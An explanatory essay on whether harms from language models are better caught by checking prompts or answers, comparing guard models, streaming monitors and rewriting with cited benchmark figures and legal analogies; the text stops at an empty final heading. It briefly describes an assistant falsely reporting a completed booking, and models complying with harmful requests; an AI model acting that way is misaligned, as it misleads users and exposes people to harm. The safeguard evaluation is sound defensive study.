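# Which Harms Are Better Caught Before an AI Model Generates Its Answer, and Which After

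## What counts as catching a harm before generation or after it?

Content moderation for language models means keeping a model's harmful text away from the people it could hurt, and from people who would use it to hurt others. A company that runs a chatbot can do this at several points. It can refuse a request before the model starts writing, interrupt the model partway, check the finished answer before anybody reads it, or review old conversations and repair what went wrong. At each point, the company has different information and can prevent different things. The best point probably depends on the harm. A swearword is visible in a single sentence, but a tendency to write weaker job references for women may only show up across hundreds of letters.

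### How a model writes an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In an example from the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. If it picked "all", "the" now has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

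A filter can't inspect the complete answer until the last token arrives. Because the model picks tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. A check on the prompt therefore has to judge a range of possible answers, rather than the single answer that a check after generation would judge.

Two later developments, reasoning models and agents, complicate the distinction between before and after generation. Developers now train many models on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, and these reasoning models by default write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The model generates the trace token by token, just as it generates the answer, but users often see only a summary of it or nothing. Agents are models that can act by calling other programs. An agent writes a command, such as a database search, another program runs it,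 and the result joins the text from which the model continues.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an online shop's support assistant can look up orders. A customer writes that a parcel went to flat 4 by mistake and asks for the resident's name and phone number.

When the message arrives, the shop has the customer's words, any earlier conversation, and the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instruction to the model. A prompt check tests the request and its context before the model writes anything. It can show that somebody wants a stranger's number, but not whether the model would give it out, because the model might decline or offer to send a courier instead.

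If the assistant is a reasoning model, it next produces a trace. The trace may contain a plan to find the order for flat 4 and read out the contact details, which is new evidence available before any of the answer exists. Then the agent queries the database, and the neighbour's number enters the model's context for the first time.

While the model writes its answer, the shop can use decoding-time steering, which changes the probabilities of the next token to make unwanted text less likely. It can also run a streaming monitor, which scores the text token by token and can stop it midway. The evidence improves as the text grows, since "Your neighbour is" reveals little until an eleven-digit phone number follows. Once the draft is complete, an answer check can compare those digits with the customer's own record. An exchange check, which covers both the prompt and the answer, works better still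 because giving out a phone number is proper when the customer has asked for their own. The model can also review and revise its own draft, which is called self-critique.

After release, the customer already has the number, but the shop has more evidence than at any earlier point: the logs, the neighbour's complaint, and thousands of other conversations. It can run an aggregate audit, which reviews many outputs together to look for patterns that no single output shows.

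Researchers usually divide this sequence into three stages. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on guardrails, which are external safeguards that monitor a model without altering it, and groups them by when they act. Pre-processing guardrails examine the input before it reaches the model, which can avoid the computation needed to generate an answer. Intra-processing guardrails examine the model's internal states or gradients while it runs, which normally requires access that customers of a closed model don't have. Post-processing guardrails examine the output, so they can't act until the model has produced an answer.

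This scheme is a sensible starting point, but it classifies checks by when they run, which isn't always the same as what they judge. SmoothLLM counts as post-processing. It makes several randomly garbled copies of a prompt, lets the model answer each one, and takes a vote among the answers to decide whether the original request was an attack. GradSafe counts as intra-processing, but it also judges the request, by comparing the gradients the prompt produces with those of known unsafe prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) divides defenses more finely, into six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. Training happens long before any particular request, but it largely determines how the model will respond to one.

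The phrase "before generation" is ambiguous for a reasoning model, because the model generates a reasoning trace before its answer. It is more useful to draw the line just before the first token of the answer. A check on the trace then counts as a check before generation, although it happens later than a check on the prompt and can use more information.

### The commitment point

The phrase "after generation" has a bigger ambiguity. The shop might check the finished draft while it is still on the server, in which case a failed check delays the customer by a few seconds and doesn't affect the neighbour. Or it might check the answer after the customer has read it. The commitment point, which falls between these two checks, is the moment after which nobody can withhold the output because the system has shown it, sent it or acted on it. An answer check takes place before the commitment point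 unless stated otherwise.

Operators can move this point with a single setting. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. In the default mode, Bedrock scans each chunk of text before sending it to the user. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so users can see inappropriate text before the scan detects it and Bedrock blocks the rest. Even with the same model and filter, only the default mode protects the neighbour. Bedrock doesn't support masking sensitive information in asynchronous mode, since masking is of little use once someone has read the text.

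A prompt check can also come too late. According to OpenAI's documentation, its agent toolkit by default starts the check and the model at the same time to save time, so the model may already have run tools by the time the prompt fails the check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents, recommends finishing the input check before the agent starts whenever the cost or risk of starting is too high.

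An agent has a separate commitment point for each action that affects the world, and another for its final answer. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* that a filter on the response cannot prevent tool actions that ran before it. OpenAI's developer guide describes checks around individual tool calls and a pause for human approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits or shell commands. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for models and agents, lets an operator scan an agent's work at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. If the operator turns on the violence filter only for the input and final output, the filter does not scan tool calls or their responses.

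### Five kinds of harm

Toxic language is abusive or demeaning, as when a support assistant tells a customer that only an idiot loses a receipt. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of harmful content, separates explicit toxicity, such as profanity and slurs, from implicit toxicity, which uses sarcasm, euphemism or metaphor and depends on knowledge that writer and reader share. A word list can find much of the explicit kind but almost none of the implicit kind.

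Hazardous instructions give a reader practical help in causing serious damage. Jurafsky and Martin mention cyberattacks, fraud and biological or chemical weapons. A milder example is the steps for opening someone else's bicycle lock. Such instructions can be polite and accurate, since the damage comes from what the reader does with them.

Bias is a systematic difference in how a model's outputs treat different groups. Suppose a model writes reference letters for Anna and Andrew, who have identical records, and praises her warmth but his leadership. Each letter is unobjectionable on its own. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the outputs from a counterfactual pair, which is two prompts that are identical except for one attribute, such as a person's sex.

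A privacy leak discloses personal information, such as the neighbour's phone number, to someone with no right to it. That number came from a database, but leaked information can also come from the conversation or from training data. Large collections of web text contain phone numbers and email addresses, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that filtering doesn't always remove them.

A model's answer is deceptive if it leads the reader towards a false belief and conflicts with information in the model's own context or trace. For example, an assistant might report a restaurant booking when its log contains no booking. Hallucination is a broader term for factually incorrect text, including invented people and events, and does not imply deception. For example, a model can get a date wrong when nothing in its context contradicts it.

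These categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues say the same of their own scheme, which classes threats to publish someone's private details as harassment. By the definitions above, such a threat may be both toxic and a privacy leak. A demeaning stereotype is both toxic and biased. Instructions for obtaining another person's social security number are hazardous instructions, and the harm they cause is a loss of privacy. One answer may therefore need two checks at different times. Commercial filters also cover the five harms unevenly. Foundry's list of risks includes hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, with personal data in preview, but has no entries specifically for unequal treatment or deception.

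### How to score a check

Many of these checks rely on a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as harmful or safe. Llama Guard, for instance, considers the prompt together with the answer, and WildGuard reports whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. To score a guard model, researchers compare its labels with a reference set, usually from human annotators. That gives four counts: harmful items that the guard flags (true positives, TP), harmful items it misses (false negatives, FN), harmless items it flags (false positives, FP) and harmless items it lets through (true negatives, TN). The usual measures follow from these:

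- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the guard catches.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which sits closer to the lower of the two.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor measure when the target is rare. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to the same textbook, gives the example of a pie company looking for the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but has a recall of zero.

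F1 also falls when harmful answers are rare. A guard with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers. On a million live answers of which 100 are harmful, it would catch 90 of them and also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision would be below 1% and its F1 about 0.02. A published F1 score can therefore be much higher than the same guard would get on live answers, and scores also vary a good deal between test sets. On a scale of 0 to 100, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists average F1 scores on six sets of model answers of 81.4 for WildGuard, 70.5 for Llama Guard 3, 68.9 for Llama Guard 4 and 62.3 for ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 3 ranges from 45.2 on one set to 89.8 on another.

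A classifier's accuracy alone doesn't determine how safe or helpful the whole system is. Wang and colleagues define an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model's answer is harmful. If a prompt check misses a dangerous request but the model declines it, no harm results. A prompt check can also correctly flag a harmful request and still make matters worse, if the user gets a stock error message when the model would have refused tactfully and offered useful advice.

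Hu and colleagues therefore score the whole pipeline. Usefulness is the share of all requests that end with a safe, relevant answer on the user's screen. Harmful exposure is the share of all requests that end with a harmful one. A refusal can count as relevant if it engages with the request, while a generic refusal doesn't. Both measures are necessary, since a system that blocks everything has a harmful exposure of zero and a usefulness of zero. Their test on 1,250 conversations shows how different the component and the system can look. Without any filter, 46 answers were harmful, and a production filter on the answers missed 30 of them. That is a recall of 35%, which sounds dreadful, but harmful exposure was 2.4%, down from 3.7%, because the model had handled most requests safely to begin with. (The prompts were deliberately rich in harmful requests, so neither exposure figure is an estimate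 for ordinary traffic.)

A harm is better caught at one moment than at another if stepping in at that moment leaves less of the harm with acceptable drawbacks. The drawbacks are delay, extra computing, and over-refusal, which means blocking requests that the model could have answered safely. Wang and colleagues measure delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, and they measure memory use the same way. To balance harm reduction against these drawbacks, Hu and colleagues suggest setting a ceiling on harmful exposure and choosing the most useful arrangement that stays under it and passes a separate speed test.

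This rule is reasonable for a chatbot that might be rude. Other uses need more care, because harmful exposure gives an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent the same weight, so the ceiling has to be far lower for some harms than for others. The measure also covers only what appears on the user's screen, one answer at a time. It may therefore miss an agent that emails a customer's file to a stranger and then reports that the task is complete, or a thousand references that are each slightly unfair.

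## Does checking the answer work better than checking the prompt?

Checking the answer works better in principle than checking the prompt, as long as waiting for the answer has no drawbacks. In practice it does have drawbacks, and the filters that read answers make many mistakes. Whether checking the answer is still better depends mostly on how often the model responds to a bad request with a bad answer.

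### The information argument

Write x for the prompt and y for the answer. A prompt check has to act on P(harm given x), the probability that this prompt leads to a harmful answer. An exchange check can act on P(harm given x, y), the probability that this particular answer to this particular prompt is harmful. The prompt check's number is an average of the exchange check's numbers, weighted by how likely the model is to write each answer:

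P(harm given x) = Σ P(y given x) × P(harm given x, y), summed over every possible answer y.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. If a model declines nine times out of ten and gives instructions the tenth time, a check on the prompt assigns the same 10% risk to all ten runs, while a check on the whole exchange can tell the nine refusals from the set of instructions.

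Suppose a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1 unit and showing a harmful answer as a loss of C units. If the probability of harm is p, the average loss is 1 − p from blocking and C × p from showing, so it is best to block whenever p is above 1/(1 + C). With C = 20, that threshold is just under 5%. The prompt check therefore blocks all ten runs, nine of them needlessly, while the exchange check blocks only the instructions and incurs no loss.

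A checker that is given both the prompt x and the answer y can use any rule that depends on x alone, because it can ignore y. So its lowest achievable average loss can't be higher than that of a checker given only the prompt, and it is strictly lower whenever some possible answer would change the decision.

This claim applies to the best possible rule, but a real guard model may read a long answer less reliably than a short prompt. The claim also doesn't cover a check that sees the answer without the prompt, when "Yes, the second one works faster" could be advice about paint or about poison. It also ignores limits on computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones for some models, and no efficient filter can recognise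 harmful answers in some settings.

Mishra and colleagues measured how much checking the answer adds for ordinary models and classifiers. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and a Gemini model labelled the 41,944 resulting exchanges. Two people checked 1,050 of the exchanges and agreed with Gemini on more than 92%. About 53% of the prompts came with a "malicious" label, but only 509 of all the prompts, or 8.5%, drew a harmful answer from any model. Of those 509, 159 drew a harmful answer from just one model and only 18 did so from all seven. A prompt check that takes no account of which model it protects can't predict well whether that model will give a harmful answer.

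They then fine-tuned five classifiers on these exchanges and tested them with and without the answer. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision across thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.04, because only 3.6% of the exchanges were harmful. Four of the classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the answer. The fifth, Llama Guard, scored 0.05 from the prompt alone and 0.885 with the answer.

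These figures probably overstate the gap. All five classifiers were trained on complete exchanges and then tested without the answers, and a classifier trained on prompts alone might do better. Many of the examples labeled malicious are also prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions but don't necessarily ask for anything dangerous. Still, even the smallest improvement, 0.19, is large.

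### What waiting costs

A prompt check can save the computing needed to generate an answer, which is a key motivation for *NeuroFilter* (2026), a proposed prompt filter against privacy attacks on agents. The saving depends on how much traffic the filter blocks. When Hu and colleagues replayed two days of production traffic, 150,454 requests, filters on prompts and answers together blocked 0.15% of them, so skipping generation for blocked prompts would save almost no computing. The saving could matter more for a service under sustained attack, or for an agent that takes an hour per run.

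Delay is a bigger problem for most chatbots. The check itself is quick. In the same paper, a small open filter took 0.012 seconds per answer and 0.008 seconds per prompt. But if the operator checks the complete answer before showing it, the user sees nothing until the model finishes. A prompt check avoids this wait because it can run alongside the model. Some newer guards shorten the wait by scoring unfinished text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one, the streaming version of the Qwen3Guard models.

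The information argument supports checking the answer only if the check comes before the commitment point, and a check on an agent's final answer may come after that point. The evidence below is from chat, where the operator can usually withhold the answer.

### How bad must one harmful answer be?

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 100 look suspicious, and 10 of those are the only ones that lead to harmful answers. A prompt check that blocks all 100 prevents every harmful answer, but it also blocks 90 prompts that would have led to harmless answers. An answer check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate blocks 9 of the 10 harmful answers and lets 1 through. It also blocks about 10 of the 990 harmless answers.

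The prompt check therefore prevents one more exposure but causes about 80 more needless refusals. It is the better choice only if one exposure is worse than about 80 needless refusals (C > 80). C seems much lower than that for a crude joke, but it may be far higher for weapons-related content, where developers have started to use exchange checks.

The break-even point moves a lot with the model's own behaviour. Keep the 100 suspicious prompts and the same answer check, and let the model give harmful answers to more of them:

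| Harmful answers to the 100 suspicious prompts | Needless refusals, prompt check | Needless refusals, answer check | Harmful answers shown, answer check | Break-even C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9.9 | 1 | 80 |
| 30 | 70 | 9.7 | 3 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 9.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 70 | 30 | 9.3 | 7 | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.1 | 9 | 0.1 |

If a model complies with nearly every request, the prompt already predicts the answer well, so checking the answer mainly adds errors by missing harmful answers. Most prompt blocks are unnecessary when the model would decline nearly every request anyway.

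The example's assumption that every harmful answer follows a suspicious prompt favors the prompt check. If 2 of the 10 harmful answers followed ordinary-looking prompts instead, the prompt check would let 2 harmful answers through and refuse 92 people needlessly. The answer check would then do better on both measures, whatever the value of C.

### The Microsoft and Goodfire comparison

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire published the most direct test so far. They ran the same filter on the prompt only, on the answer only, and on both, where flagging either one led to a block.

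Their main benchmark is the set of 1,250 conversations used in the earlier example of a filter with 35% recall. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered 961, without a system prompt or any filtering. People then labelled each prompt and each answer, and the authors counted Medium or High severity as harmful. The filter was Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial product, set to block Medium and High severity.

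They repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to chatbots. This time GPT-5 wrote the answers, a different filter did the blocking, and language models rather than people judged the results.

| Arrangement | Usefulness, Microsoft benchmark | Harmful exposure, Microsoft benchmark | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
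| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Prompt only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Answer only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Prompt and answer | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Answer, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 95.99% | 0.62% |

Leaving rewriting aside, filtering answers was more useful in both settings, and filtering prompts was safer. The best choice therefore depends on the operator's limit for harmful exposure. On the Microsoft benchmark, filtering only answers is best if the limit is 2.40% or higher. Filtering only prompts is best for limits from 1.28% up to 2.40%, and only the combination of both filters meets limits from 0.96% up to 1.28%. No tested arrangement gets below 0.96%. On ToxicChat, the corresponding thresholds are 0.62%, 0.28% and 0.19%.

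On the Microsoft benchmark, moving the filter from the answer to the prompt would have prevented 14 exposures and lost 473 useful answers, or about 34 lost answers for each exposure prevented. On ToxicChat, it would have prevented 19 exposures and lost 466 useful answers, or about 25 for each. Both ratios are lower than the 80 in the invented example, mainly because the real answer filter missed so much harmful content.

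Using both filters is less useful than using one because blocking whenever either filter fires is a crude way to combine their results. The filter scores the prompt and the answer separately, so the study doesn't include an exchange check, which considers the two together and could let through a calm, sensible answer to an alarming prompt.

The prompt filter lost so many useful answers because the models rarely gave harmful answers, even to harmful prompts. The 618 harmful prompts produced 37 harmful answers. The filter judged most prompts correctly. The published rates imply that it blocked 622 conversations, and the annotators had labelled the prompt harmful in 581 of those. The 632 harmless prompts produced another 9 harmful answers, which even a perfect prompt classifier would have let through.

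*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) analyses the same conversations. In one, the prompt is a neutral sentence saying that the thumbscrew is a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The model agrees and explains how the plates crush the victim's fingers and often break the bones, which the annotators rated as Medium violence. Using a looser definition of harm that includes Low severity, the paper finds that blocking every prompt that people had labelled harmful would stop 77% of the harmful answers, but only 13% of the blocked prompts would have received a harmful answer.

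### Is a good refusal worth anything?

The figure of 34 useful answers per exposure depends heavily on what counts as useful, since a tactful refusal of a harmful prompt qualifies but a stock error message doesn't.

One could reasonably argue that someone who sends a hateful or violent prompt has no great claim to a thoughtful answer, so only blocks of harmless prompts should count as needless refusals. The prompt filter blocked 41 of those and the answer filter blocked 26. By that count, filtering prompts causes 15 more needless refusals and prevents 14 exposures, so the number of extra refusals per exposure prevented falls from about 34 to about 1. On ToxicChat, it falls from about 25 to 1.5. Most of the case for the answer filter therefore depends on how the model responds to harmful prompts.

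In these four categories, the answers do seem useful. One prompt in the benchmark contains the claim that Hindus are less successful because they are unintelligent. The model replied that there was no scientific basis for this and explained how education, history and discrimination affect success. Some replies to messages close to self-harm included crisis lines. An error message would be a poor substitute for either. The argument for letting the model answer is much weaker when someone wants working instructions for a crime, because they should only get a refusal anyway.

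The production replay suggests that the choice of filters makes little difference on ordinary traffic. It compared filtering both prompts and answers with filtering answers only, and did not test filtering prompts only. Dropping the prompt filter reduced blocked requests from about 224 to 172 and increased harmful answers shown by about two, out of more than 150,000. Automatic graders supplied the labels because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations.

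The answer filter remained more useful than the prompt filter with the threshold set to Low or High. The High setting gives some reason for worry, though, because the reported rates imply that the answer filter let through all seven of the benchmark's High-severity answers, while the prompt filter stopped two. Seven cases can't establish much, but these are the answers an operator would most want to catch.

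Results may differ in other settings. The prompts in the main benchmark are single English messages that annotators wrote for it, so the study can't show what happens over a long conversation. Both filters also suit short, prompt-like text better than long answers. A filter designed for answers might catch some of the 30 that Azure missed, which would improve the results for checking answers.

### Rewriting a flagged answer

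Hu and colleagues also tried replacing flagged answers instead of blocking them. In the version they preferred, probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) determine whether a flagged exchange should get a safer version of the answer or a polite refusal. Qwen3-4B, a small model, writes the replacement, and the original filter checks it. If the replacement fails, the system blocks it.

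Of the 120 flagged answers in the Microsoft benchmark, 117 were replaced with answers that passed the filter, and human reviewers judged all 117 replacements safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.68% to 95.04%. That is slightly higher than with no filter, because the system turned some harmful answers into safe ones. Harmful exposure stayed at 2.40% because the same 30 harmful answers reached users without being flagged or rewritten.

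Choosing and writing the replacement took 0.47 seconds on average, not counting the original answer or the filter calls. When a large language model did the choosing instead of the probes, it took almost 14 seconds.

The gain in usefulness is real, but the measure overstates it because it counts replacing a safe answer with a refusal as a success. Only 16 of the 120 flagged answers were harmful, yet the probes sent 83 for refusal, so refusals replaced at least 67 safe answers. In a reviewed sample, the refusals averaged 61 words, while the original answers averaged 326. The rebuttal of the claim about Hindus became a short statement that the request violated policy, with a suggestion to look at reliable data. Some replies on topics close to self-harm lost their crisis information. Operators who adopt rewriting should explicitly protect that kind of content.

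The comparison also varies both the timing of the check and the severity of the response. An operator could respond more gently to flagged prompts, for example by sending them to a more cautious model instead of blocking them. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, so part of the advantage of rewriting over prompt blocking may come from the gentler response rather than the later check.

### When the model complies with most harmful requests

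*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026) makes prompt checks look much better. Cognetti and Krishnamachari protected a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement the developer specifies. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

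Without a filter, the model answered 527 of the harmful prompts (73.2%). When Jev blocked every prompt it scored at 0.5 or above, the model answered 17 (2.4%), but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). Not every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful. One of the authors read a random sample of 40 unfiltered answers and found 34 harmful. If that share holds, around 62% of the harmful prompts led to harmful answers without a filter. The corresponding figure in the Microsoft benchmark was 6%.

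The gate stopped about 430 harmful answers and refused 24 more safe prompts. Even if safe answers to harmful prompts also count as losses, it lost about one answer for every four harmful ones it prevented. Counted the same way, the prompt filter in the Microsoft benchmark lost about 19 useful answers for each harmful one it prevented, compared with no filter.

The paper did not test checking answers alone, although it could have, because every answer that wasn't a refusal had been scored. It did test a compromise in which Jev blocks prompts that score 0.9 or more, passes those below 0.3, and reviews the answers to those in between. This reduced refusals of safe prompts to 4.0% but raised the share of harmful prompts answered to 5.6%. A prompt gate tuned to the same 4.0% of refusals let only 4.6% through. With better thresholds, the compromise let 3.9% through. But when thresholds were chosen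 on one part of the data and tested on the rest, this advantage disappeared, and the best version of the compromise reviewed no answers.

The reviewer was at a disadvantage because it never saw the prompt. Jev gave the question "Where can I find people to shoot?" a score of 0.78 and the model's answer 0.01. The answer may have been harmless, or it may only have looked harmless without the question. Of the 13 answers the reviewer blocked, 6 were safe. These results are weak evidence against exchange checks, because they don't test a reviewer that sees the prompt and answer together.

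The model's safety training probably explains most of the difference between the two studies' results. The arithmetic in the table above predicts this pattern, since blocking harmful prompts prevents few harmful answers per blocked prompt when 6% of those prompts lead to one, and about ten times as many when 62% do. The model listed as "Qwen2.5-1.5B" lacks the "Instruct" suffix that Qwen gives to its instruction-trained models, so it was probably the raw pretrained version, with little or no training to refuse. When the Qwen Team needed unsafe answers to train Qwen3Guard, it used pretrained models of this kind because its safety-trained ones rarely produced any.

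Size alone doesn't seem to explain why some models give harmful answers more often than others. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 2.5% of all prompts, while the worst of the seven models, a Gemma model with 27 billion, did so for 6.2%. Developers' choices matter among large models too. Hu, Wei and Atluri gave six models the same 600 public prompts. According to an automatic grader, gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to 7.4% of the harmful prompts and Grok 4 to 27.0%.

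But the two studies also differ in their filters, their prompts and what they count. Cognetti and Krishnamachari count any refusal of a harmful prompt as a success, whatever produces it, while Hu and colleagues also judge the quality of the refusal. This difference could explain much of the contrast between the studies, since the figure per exposure fell from 34 to about 1 when that distinction was removed. A cleaner test would run the pretrained and safety-trained versions of one model through the same filters at every placement.

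### Why high scores on prompts can mislead

Guard models usually score higher when judging prompts than when judging answers. On English tests, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an average F1 of 90.0 for prompts and 83.9 for answers. All seven older guards that the Qwen Team tested also scored higher on prompts, by 4 to 13 points. Based on these scores alone, an operator would check prompts.

The F1 for prompts measures how closely a classifier's output matches a dataset's prompt labels, not whether the answers would have been harmful, and dataset builders disagree about which prompts are unsafe. Qwen3Guard's scores show this disagreement. The model has a middle category, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from the Aegis dataset, strict mode scores 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. On ToxicChat, loose mode scores higher, at 82.8 to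 strict mode's 68.9. On the answer datasets, the two modes never differ by more than about 6 points.

The Qwen Team suspects that the datasets reflect different philosophies. Some label borderline prompts as safe, on the assumption that the model will answer them safely ("trust-but-verify"). Others label risky prompts as unsafe even if the answer might have been harmless ("prevent-at-source"). A guard can score very well on the second kind by blocking prompts that a well-trained model would have answered safely. The average of 90.0 also uses the better-scoring mode for each test, which an operator who has to pick one setting can't do.

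Answers are harder to judge in some ways. Hu, Wei and Atluri used GPT-5 to grade the Microsoft conversations and got an F1 of 0.87 for prompts and 0.31 for answers. The answers were about ten times as long as the prompts, and many discussed something harmful to explain or warn against it. Almost half the errors involved educational or explanatory text, and most of the rest came from alarming words in harmless passages.

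But F1 fell partly because harmful labels were nearly six times rarer among the answers. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless cases among the prompts and 5% among the answers. The main decline was in recall, which fell from 92% to 48%.

In Chinese, however, the largest Qwen3Guard scores higher on answers (87.1) than on prompts (85.1), as do six of the seven older guards. The test sets for prompts and answers differ in both languages, so neither gap is strong evidence of which task is easier.

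The Azure filter matches the human labels in the Microsoft benchmark much better on prompts (F1 of about 0.94) than on answers (about 0.19). Users still got 473 more useful answers when it filtered answers than when it filtered prompts, so a filter's F1 can be a poor guide to the results users get.

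## What do law and platform moderation suggest about acting early or late?

The tests so far suggest that a prompt check suits a model that complies with most harmful requests, and an answer check suits one that refuses most of them. But the same model can produce both a crude joke and a working recipe for poison, and an operator may want to stop them at different stages. Lawmakers, courts and social media companies have had to choose between acting early and late for much longer than AI developers have, and their experience suggests which features of a harm might matter to that choice.

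### Safety rules or lawsuits

A city can inspect a restaurant's kitchen before it opens, or it can wait and let customers sue if the food poisons them. The legal economist Shavell (1984) compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* and named four conditions that affect the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The book chapter *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the reasons in more detail.

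If the people carrying out an activity understand its dangers better than the state does, it is better to act late, because the harm is evidence of how dangerous the act was. An official who doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire can't set a sensible fine for leaving it there, but can see an injury. The same applies when the state doesn't know what someone is about to do, so it may be better to punish people who brandish guns than to stop everyone from carrying one. If the state knows more, it is better to act early. A farmer who doesn't know that an insecticide causes cancer won't respond to the threat of a later penalty, so a ban works better, unless the state can tell the farmer about the danger.

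The ability to pay matters because a lawsuit can't take more than a person owns. Suppose an act is worth $50 to someone but has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, so the act does more harm than good. If the person pays only when the harm happens, the threat of a lawsuit deters them only if they have at least $500 to lose, since 10% of $500 is $50. A fine charged every time someone does the act, whether or not it causes harm, works on anyone with $50. This favours early action against harms that are rare but enormous, such as a nuclear accident, which could cost far more than the plant's owner could pay.

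Lawsuits also do not deter people who expect to get away with causing harm. Someone who pollutes a reservoir is hard to catch, so a fence may work better than a penalty. Similarly, a cancer patient may never be able to trace the illness to a radiation leak years earlier.

Waiting until harm occurs is usually cheaper to administer, because most dangerous behaviour doesn't hurt anyone and courts only have to deal with the cases that do. Shavell guesses that judging every act that might cause an accident would mean at least a thousand times as many cases. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent a lot of bad driving, but it would be far too expensive. Prevention is sometimes cheaper, though, as with the fence.

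In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both generally works best, since regulators lack information and injurers sometimes escape paying. Shavell argues that existing law roughly fits the four conditions, but calls much of that discussion "frankly conjectural", so the theory is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than as evidence.

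The condition about knowledge carries over to language models most easily. A prompt check has to predict what will happen, like an official guessing what somebody will do, while an answer check can examine what the model actually wrote. The condition about running costs hardly carries over, because filters are fast enough for an operator to check every exchange. The main drawback of filtering is that it blocks some useful answers by mistake.

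The other two conditions mostly affect checks after release, which help only if somebody notices the harm and somebody can put it right. A customer who gets a rude answer can report it, but if the assistant gives a user a neighbour's phone number, the neighbour may never find out, and the user, who wanted the number, won't complain.

### Why courts distrust early action against speech

A prior restraint is an official order or licensing rule that forbids publication in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts rarely allow one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close newspapers as public nuisances, although people could still sue the publisher for libel. The court allowed exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from revealing when troopships will sail in wartime. The harm from such a disclosure is severe, and a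 later court case can't undo it.

Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, describe prevention as a form of censorship, whereas punishment afterwards condemns something that has happened. Legal scholars usually add practical objections to censorship. A censor has to predict the damage, while a court can look at the published text and its effects. A censor may also review everything, most of which nobody would have taken to court. And the public can't judge the censor's mistakes, because it never sees the suppressed text.

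The constitutional rule restricts governments, so it doesn't stop a company from filtering its own chatbot. But the last objection applies strongly to prompt checks. When an operator blocks a prompt instead of a finished answer, a reviewer has no answer to read later when deciding whether the block was justified. To find out how many of those blocks were needless, the operator has to generate the missing answers anyway, at least for a sample.

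### Moderation before and after publication

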